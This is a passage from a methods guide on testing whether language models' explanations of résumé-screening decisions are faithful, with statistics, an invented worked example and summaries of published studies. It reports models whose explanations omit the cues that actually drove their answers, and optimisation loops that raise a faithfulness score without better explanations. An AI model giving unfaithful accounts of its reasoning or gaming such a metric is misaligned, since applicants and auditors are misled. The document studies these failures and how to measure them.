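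A test of explanations also needs two safeguards that a test of accuracy doesn't: the frozen answering prompt and the shared edit limit.

### An invented example

All figures in this example are invented. A tester takes 200 rejected applications and six prompts, of which three are wordings of a plain request and three are engineered. The tester runs each prompt three times on every application. The table gives the flip rates.

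| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | All runs | Selection half | Reporting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, baseline | 58.5% | 61.5% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Plain, second wording | 61.0% | 57.5% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 60.3% | 58.3% |
| Plain, third wording | 54.5% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| Few-shot | 64.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 61.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 60.5% | 63.5% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 60.7% | 62.7% |
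| Critique stage | 59.0% | 62.5% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 60.3% | 59.0% |

The mean over all prompts is 60.1 percent, the range is 55.8 to 64.2 percent, and the worst prompt is the third plain wording. A report should include all three, because readers can't spot the weak wording from the mean alone or tell how typical the extremes are from just the range.

### Repeat noise and prompt sensitivity

With one run per prompt, a tester can't tell whether two results differ because of the prompts or because the model varies from run to run. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit.

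The amount of repeat noise differs from task to task. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five runs of the same exam differed very little, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.58 points. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 outputs for every pair of model and prompt, 12,000 in all, and used a statistical model to divide the variation among models, prompts, combinations of the two and repeats. For explanations from a single model, a similar division would be:

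result = overall flip rate + application + prompt + application-by-prompt + repeat noise

The application term covers applications that are easy or hard under every prompt. The application-by-prompt term covers those where one prompt works and another doesn't.

The tester should estimate repeat noise from the results for individual applications, because three run totals contain very little information. In a simulation of 100 questions and five runs in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), the estimate from run totals was about 500 times as variable as the one from individual questions.

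Suppose that under the baseline prompt, 95 applications pass all three times, 55 fail all three times and 50 have mixed results. A mixed result, such as pass, pass, fail, has a variance of 1/3, and the other results have zero variance. The average variance is therefore 50/200 × 1/3, or 0.083. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives about 2.0 percentage points, which is how much the flip rate would typically vary if the tester reran the same prompt on the same applications.

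If the other prompts have similar repeat noise, the tester can subtract it from the variation between the six averages:

prompt variance = variance of the averages − repeat variance / number of repeats

In squared percentage points, this is 7.6 − 4.2/3, or about 6.2, which has a square root of 2.5 points. So the prompts differ on these 200 applications, by slightly more than one run differs from the next. Part of the repeat noise comes from the check itself, because the model may judge the same edited résumé differently in two sessions. Submitting each edit more than once would separate this part from the rest.

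### The comparison with the plain prompt

The few-shot prompt did best on the selection half, so the tester compares it with the baseline on the reporting half, where its lead shrinks from 6.7 points to 1.7.

Because both prompts ran on the same 100 applications, the tester can pair the results by subtracting the baseline's share of passes from the few-shot prompt's share for each application. The shares are equal on 62 applications, and the few-shot prompt does better on 20 and worse on 18. If the differences have a standard deviation of 33 points, the standard error of the average difference is 33/√100, or 3.3 points. The 95 percent interval for the gain is 1.7 ± 6.5 points, or −4.8 to 8.2.

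Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a standard error of about 6.1 points. Pairing helps because hard applications tend to be hard under both prompts, and subtracting one result from the other removes that shared difficulty. Wang gives a similar example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In an unpaired, single-run comparison, two models with accuracy near 50 percent would have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the results and averaging over repeated runs reduces that to 2 to 4 points.

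The example is still too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points, the tester would need about 350 applications in the reporting half. Unlimited repeats would only reduce this to about 175, because repeats average out the variation between runs of the model but not the variation from which applications were sampled.

A paired test such as McNemar's can also miss instability, because it compares the number of cases that changed in one direction with the number that changed in the other. If 30 explanations go from pass to fail and another 30 go from fail to pass, the test finds no difference, although 60 applicants got a different result. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* used McNemar's test to compare a model's answers to reworded sets of questions, and concluded that the models were stable because it found no significant differences.

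The tester could also plan to compare the two kinds of prompt as groups, without picking a winner. Over all 200 applications, the three engineered prompts average 61.8 percent and the three plain ones 58.4, a gain of 3.4 points. For these six prompts, the 95 percent interval for the gain is roughly 0.8 to 6.1 points. If they are treated as a sample of all the prompts someone might write, the differences among them add uncertainty, and the interval widens to about −1.6 to 8.5. With only three prompts of each kind, the tester can claim a gain for these prompts but not for engineered prompts in general.

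### Selection luck

The few-shot prompt's lead probably shrank because the prompt had come first partly by luck. With one run per prompt, a flip rate of 60 percent on 200 applications has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If all six prompts were equally good, the highest of their measured flip rates would still be, on average, 1.27 standard errors above the true rate, or about 4.4 points. For 13 prompts, the number of formats that Pawar and colleagues compared, the figure is 1.67 standard errors, or about 5.8 points.

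These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent. When all prompts run on the same applications, an easy sample raises every score together and gives no prompt an advantage. In the invented example, luck is then expected to add about 3.0 points to the best of the six scores, down from 4.4, and three repeats reduce this to about 2.1. On the selection half, which has only 100 applications, luck is expected to add about 3.0 points even with three repeats. The few-shot prompt scored 5.9 points above the average of the six on the selection half and 2.2 points above it on the reporting half.

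Luck inflates the best prompt's score more when there are more prompts or fewer cases. Mizrahi and colleagues scored each wording on 100 samples and had an average of 240 wordings per task on one benchmark. If 240 wordings all had a true accuracy of 50 percent and independent errors, the best would score about 64 percent. Their advice to confirm the best wording on new samples is therefore essential.

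Scores are most inflated when a program keeps rewriting a prompt and testing it on the same cases. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items when the test had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a reporting set has to be large as well as separate.

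*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from the researcher's choice of prompt, since the prompt with the highest score tends to be one that happened to suit the sample. This can happen even if the model learns nothing from the test cases. An employee who tries 12 draft prompts on the same applications and mentions only the last has the same problem as an automated search.

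A single split leaves only half of the applications for reporting the gain, so the tester can also swap the halves and repeat the test. In the example, the chain-of-thought prompt does best on the original reporting half, but it beats the baseline by only 0.7 points on the original selection half. The two gains average 1.2 points, which estimates how much the employer gains by trying six prompts and keeping the best. A different prompt wins on each half, which shows how uncertain the choice is.

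*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a method called SIREN. It fixes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits a separate set of test items in two, selecting on one part and reporting results on the other. In experiments with 11 open-weight models, reporting the winning prompt's score on the same data used to select it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference. Some of that gap is a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one rather than luck, because the reference gives every prompt on the shortlist nearly equal weight when scores are close.

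### Several comparisons and equal budgets

Comparing five prompts with the baseline gives five chances of a false alarm. At the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent if the tests were independent, and with 12 comparisons it would be 46 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. Holm's version is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5 percent. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.012, 0.03 and 0.40, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first result is significant.

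If the tester chooses one prompt on the selection half and makes a single comparison on the reporting half, no correction is needed. A correction is needed if the tester also looks at the other prompts on the reporting half and switches to chain-of-thought because it scored 62.7 percent there. Hu and Tang point out that a significance test's stated error rate holds only for one fixed candidate on new items, and that it no longer holds if the tester first picks the best candidate on those same items.

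A fair comparison also needs equal compute budgets. The example takes at least 7,400 calls to the model: 200 decisions, 3,600 explanations and 3,600 checks. If the critique stage uses separate calls to draft, criticise and revise, each explanation takes three calls instead of one. The few-shot prompt needs only one call, but its ten sample résumés may add thousands of tokens.

The employer could instead use the extra calls to run the plain prompt more than once. Under this baseline, 145 of the 200 applications passed at least once in three runs. A tool that asked up to three times, checked each edit and returned one that worked would give 72.5 percent of applicants a working edit, more than any engineered prompt achieved in a single attempt. The comparison is fair only if the finished tool will run these checks. An engineered prompt might also do better with the same number of attempts.

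If a specialist spends a week on the few-shot prompt and five minutes on the plain request, the result also partly reflects that difference in effort. In the SIREN experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared models at fixed search budgets, from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. A tester can do the same on a small scale by allowing every prompt the same number of drafts and reporting calls and tokens beside the flip rate.

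### What each result permits one to claim

In the table below, "stable" means that different wordings of a request give similar results, on average and for individual applicants. "Faithful" means that the engineered prompt's average over its wordings reaches the minimum set in the first step. "Gain" means that the interval for the engineered prompt's advantage over the zero-shot prompt lies above zero and the estimate is large enough to matter. "No gain" means that the interval rules out an advantage large enough to matter.

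| Rewording | Faithfulness | Gain over zero-shot | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Faithful | No gain | For this model and task, the engineered prompt brings no worthwhile improvement over a plain request. |
| Stable | Faithful | Gain | The engineered prompt works in any of the tested wordings. Whether the plain request is good enough depends on its own score. |
| Stable | Not faithful | No gain | None of the tested prompts gives reliable explanations. An untested one might. |
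| Stable | Not faithful | Gain | The engineered prompt helps, but its explanations still fall short. |
| Unstable | Faithful | No gain | The explanations are good enough on average, but an applicant's result depends on the wording. |
| Unstable | Faithful | Gain | The engineered prompt is better on average. A button can use one exact wording if that wording also passed on new cases. |
| Unstable | Not faithful | No gain | The engineering did not help, and a result from one wording is a poor guide to another. |
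| Unstable | Not faithful | Gain | The engineered prompt raises the average for the tested wordings, but its explanations remain unreliable. |

The invented example fits none of these rows. Its interval of −4.9 to 8.2 points includes both zero and the five-point gain the tester was looking for, so the tester can't claim a gain or rule one out.

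## What to do when explanations fail the test

In the invented example, two in five of the edits from the baseline request did not change the screening model's answer. An employer with a similar result could check each explanation before an applicant sees it, or have a program search for a better prompt. The employer could also combine the explanations with outside tests or retrain the model, but both take more work.

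### Checking each explanation before use

The easiest remedy is to run the self-consistency check on every explanation and show the applicant only those that pass. After the decision, checking a counterfactual takes two model calls, one to request it and one to submit the edited résumé in a new session. Checking a feature attribution also takes two, because software can remove the cited feature without another call.

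| Procedure for one decision | Extra calls |
|---|---|
| One explanation, checked once | 2 |
| One explanation, checked once, plus the unedited résumé again | 3 |
| Up to three explanations, each checked once | 2 to 6 |
| Up to three explanations, each of which must pass twice | 3 to 9 |

The check filters out bad explanations but doesn't help the model produce good ones, so some applicants will get none. Retrying helps them, but it also lets flukes through. Suppose a useless edit gets a "yes" 5 percent of the time because the model's answers vary. At least one of three useless edits would pass 14 percent of the time. Requiring each edit to pass twice would reduce that to below 1 percent if the checks were independent. They aren't independent for a borderline applicant, because almost any change may produce a "yes", so it is worth submitting the unedited résumé again.

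Removing a cited feature carries the opposite risk of rejecting true explanations. In the training study, Doi and colleagues took 1,000 social media posts that a model had classified as positive or negative, and replaced each word in turn with a marker to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Removing that word changed the answer in only 34 percent of cases for a model with 7 billion parameters, and 30 percent for one with 13 billion. For most posts, then, probably no single word would have passed the check, even if the model's explanation was accurate. When removing the cited feature doesn't change the answer, the explanation should count as "not confirmed" unless a search finds another feature whose removal does.

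Removing the degree also leaves an unnatural document. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) avoids this with activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers inside the model instead of editing the text. That requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial model has to replace the degree with another real one.

### Searching for a better prompt

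A program can also search for a prompt that gets a higher faithfulness score. It starts with a human-written prompt, uses it to get explanations for a batch of past decisions, and averages their scores. It then adds the prompt and its average score to a list, shows the list to a chat model, and asks for a new prompt that would score higher. It scores each new prompt the same way and, after a set number of rounds, keeps the one with the highest average.

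Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FaithLM*, use a score based on contradiction. An earlier version of the work, *FaithLM* (2024), gives the example of a model that answers "no" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A chat model writes the opposite claim, that similar poles pull each other closer, and the program puts this claim in front of the original question. The model now answers "yes", so the explanation counts as faithful. In general:

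score = confidence in the original answer − confidence in that answer after the contradiction

If confidence in the "no" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. FaithLM uses the score in two searches. One rewrites the explanation of a single answer for up to 20 rounds and stops as soon as the answer flips. The other rewrites the prompt, and in the 2024 experiments it ran for 50 rounds of 15 cases each. Each case takes three calls, for an explanation, a contradiction and a new answer, so the prompt search takes about 2,300 calls. An employer pays for the prompt search once, but the cost of checking grows with the number of applicants.

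The 2024 experiments tested external explainers, using GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2 to explain the answers of two small models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. After the search, contradicting the explanations flipped more answers than with two methods that don't revise their explanations. The optimised prompts also beat the original human-written prompt on test questions and on two new datasets with similar tasks. The 2026 version reports consistent gains on three datasets with several models, and explanations closer to human-written ones. However, closeness to human explanations is evidence of plausibility, and the gains in faithfulness were measured with the same score that the search was designed to raise.

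A search can raise that score without finding better explanations. Suppose the explanation for the biologist is "The applicant does not meet the requirements for an interview." Its opposite is "The applicant meets the requirements for an interview", and if this is inserted before the résumé, the model may well answer "yes". The explanation would then get a high score for restating the decision. If a model's answers followed any statement in the prompt, almost any explanation would look faithful. One control is to insert a false statement about something the explanation didn't mention and check whether the answer flips just as often.

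Stopping at the first flip inflates the result further. If each new explanation had a 10 percent chance of producing a flip, 20 attempts would produce at least one flip 88 percent of the time. The prompt search is less affected because FaithLM evaluates the final prompt on separate questions. But with 15 cases per round, a flip rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 13 points, so luck strongly affects which prompt wins. Testing on separate questions also doesn't detect circular explanations, since those would score well on any question.

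The best protection is a second measure that the search never used. The simulatability test from Mayne and colleagues would work well, because an explanation like "does not meet the requirements" does not help an observer predict how the model would treat the same applicant with a different degree. If the optimised prompt improves the contradiction score but not NSG, the simulatability measure, the search has probably exploited the contradiction score.

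Other methods revise the explanation without searching for a prompt. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, have the model criticise and rewrite its own explanation without additional training. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithful Serum*, use feature attributions to guide the text of the explanation, and report significant gains across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

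### Combining prompts with outside tests

Conventional methods such as CERTA did better than self-explanations in the record-matching study by Teofili and colleagues, but every edit they try costs a call. The researchers' hybrid method, Ellmer, uses the model's own explanations to decide which edits are worth trying:

1. Ask for feature scores with the zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot prompts.
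2. Take the k highest-scoring features from each of the three replies. For whole fields, k is half the number of fields, and for single words it is 5.
3. Count how often each feature appears and keep the k most frequent.
4. Add up the scores of the features that remain. If the total is below 0.5, increase k until it reaches that threshold or every feature is included.
5. Pass the remaining features to a conventional method, which edits only those and submits each edited record to the model.

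For the biologist, k would be 2 out of four features. Suppose the top two features are degree and experience under the first prompt, degree and skills under the second, and degree and experience again under the third. The degree appears three times, experience twice and skills once, so Ellmer would test only the degree and experience. A method that tried every combination of features would then have 3 sets to edit instead of 15. With 20 features and a k of 10, the number of sets would fall from over a million to 1,023.

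CERTA needs other records to make its edits. In a hiring version, it would take an applicant the model had accepted and copy that person's details into the biologist's résumé, one field after another, until the model's answer changed. Repeating this with many accepted applicants would show how often each field is involved in changing the answer.

When Ellmer used CERTA as its conventional method, its occlusion area, averaged over the models, was within 0.01 of full CERTA's. Both had a flip rate of 100 percent on every dataset, compared with averages of 63 to 81 percent for self-explanations that changed whole fields. The perfect rate is partly a result of CERTA's design, because it returns edits that it has already found to change the answer. Across all the conventional methods in the study, the full versions had a small but significant advantage in quality. In their results, Teofili and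 colleagues report that Ellmer used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens than the full versions, though in the abstract they claim only "up to an order of magnitude". Ellmer still uses significantly more tokens than a self-explanation.

Ellmer can't find a reason that the model never mentions. If the postcode decides the biologist's case and all three prompts rank it last, the method will test the degree and experience but not the postcode. The threshold in step 4 doesn't prevent this, because it adds up the model's own scores. Adding more prompts brought no significant improvement in the study, and there is no reason to expect one if they all miss the same feature. An auditor could instead add a few randomly chosen features to every test, along with any feature that ought to be irrelevant, such as the applicant's name. This would require more calls but would reveal some of the omissions.

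Outside tests don't settle every question about what mattered, either. Teofili and colleagues used CERTA to rank the fields twice, once by testing whole fields and once by testing their individual words. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5 and 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tested Ellmer only on record matching, where the input comes in named fields. A free-form cover letter would be harder to divide up.

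### Training the model

Training is the most demanding remedy, and it requires access to the model's weights. Nobody has true explanations to train on, so Doi and colleagues used the most influential word in each text, found by removing one word at a time, as a "pseudo-faithful" explanation. The model had to name that word for a feature attribution, blank it out for a redaction, and replace it with a word that pointed to another answer for a counterfactual.

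The models were two sizes of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each training run used 50,000 of these explanations, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to keep the model from losing its other abilities. The larger model needed about 13 GPU-hours per run, and preparing its training data took about 30 more. The table shows how often the larger model's answer changed when Doi and colleagues edited the text as its one-word explanation indicated.

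| Form of explanation | Social media posts, before and after | Text pairs, before and after | News topics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Redaction | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Counterfactual | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Across both models, the rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. The attribution figure for social media posts looks low, but it had little room to be higher because it's close to the 30 percent that the most influential word achieved before training. Training the models on correct classifications instead did little to improve their explanations.

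After learning to name the important word in a post (attribution), the larger model also got better at blanking words out (redaction) and at writing counterfactuals, perhaps because all three can depend on finding the same word. The gains carried over less well to new tasks. Attribution training on posts raised the rate by 7 points on text pairs and 4 on news topics, while redaction and counterfactual training carried over poorly.

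Training also changed the decisions. Doi and colleagues' figures show the larger model's accuracy on news topics falling from 82 to 60 percent after attribution training, although they report no significant loss. At least a fifth of its answers must have changed, and the new ones may be easier to flip. An employer who retrained the screening model this way would get explanations of a different model's decisions. Doi and colleagues also left out replies that broke the format or used more than one word, so the gains apply only to usable explanations.

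In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues trained models by rewarding their own explanations instead of giving them explanations to copy. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned a cue that had changed the answer, or if it left out a cue that had made no difference. The cues were single inserted words or opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is B", always in favour of a wrong answer. Training took about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card. The scores below are phi, the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

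| Model and type of cue | Before training | After training | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, inserted words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B, inserted words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

For inserted words, almost none of the gain from training carried over to new datasets. The gain for opinions carried over much better, but the new datasets used the same small set of opinion sentences with different questions. A model could do well by learning when to repeat a familiar phrase about a teacher or a friend, which wouldn't help it mention a postcode. Transfer between the two types of cue was close to zero, except that training Llama on opinions raised its score on inserted words from 0.05 to 0.18. Those figures come from the results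 table; the text describes the transfer in the opposite direction.

Cheah and colleagues also trained separate models to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a cue had changed their decision. These models got better at detecting influential cues on familiar data, but their ordinary explanations still didn't mention those cues. Training therefore has to reward the explanation itself.

Two features of the experiment make the scores better than an applicant should expect. Half of the cues in the data were influential, whereas inserted words rarely change an answer in practice. In one task, Siegel and colleagues found that only 1.4 percent were influential. At that rate, Llama's score of 0.54 would fall to about 0.15, assuming it was equally accurate on influential and non-influential cues. Cheah and colleagues also labeled the cues before training and never updated the labels, so part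 of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting to match them. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final scores use decisions from before or after training.

The rewarded models wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no cue, so a reader may get less context. Copying from the prompt can't explain the gains, because the models didn't copy more of it.

Neither study reports a test with reworded requests. When Doi and colleagues let the models cite any number of words, training raised the larger model's pass rate for feature attributions from 23 to 44 percent, but this changed the form of the request, not just its wording. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* reports that gains from its training generalise across domains, which doesn't show whether they generalise across wordings. Anyone who trains a model to explain itself should therefore repeat the rewording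 test afterwards, on requests that weren't in the training data.

### Advice for two readers

For someone who can only ask a plain question, "What one change to this résumé would have made your answer yes?" is more useful than "Why?" because the answer can be tested. If the chat model made the decision itself, the applicant can make that change and ask the original question again two or three times, each in a new chat with memory turned off. If the employer's system made the decision, a public chat model can't test the explanation, but the applicant can ask the employer to run the edited application. Until somebody has tested the change, the explanation isn't a good enough reason to spend a year on a course it recommended.

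An auditor with programmatic access should use explanations to choose what to test, and base the findings on how decisions change when software edits the applications. The decision prompt should stay fixed, and the edits should cover both cited features and some uncited ones, including the name and anything else that should not matter. Prompt search or training is needed only if the explanations themselves have to improve, for instance because applicants will read them. In that case, the auditor should keep one faithfulness measure and a set of applications out of the search or training, and use them for the final result.
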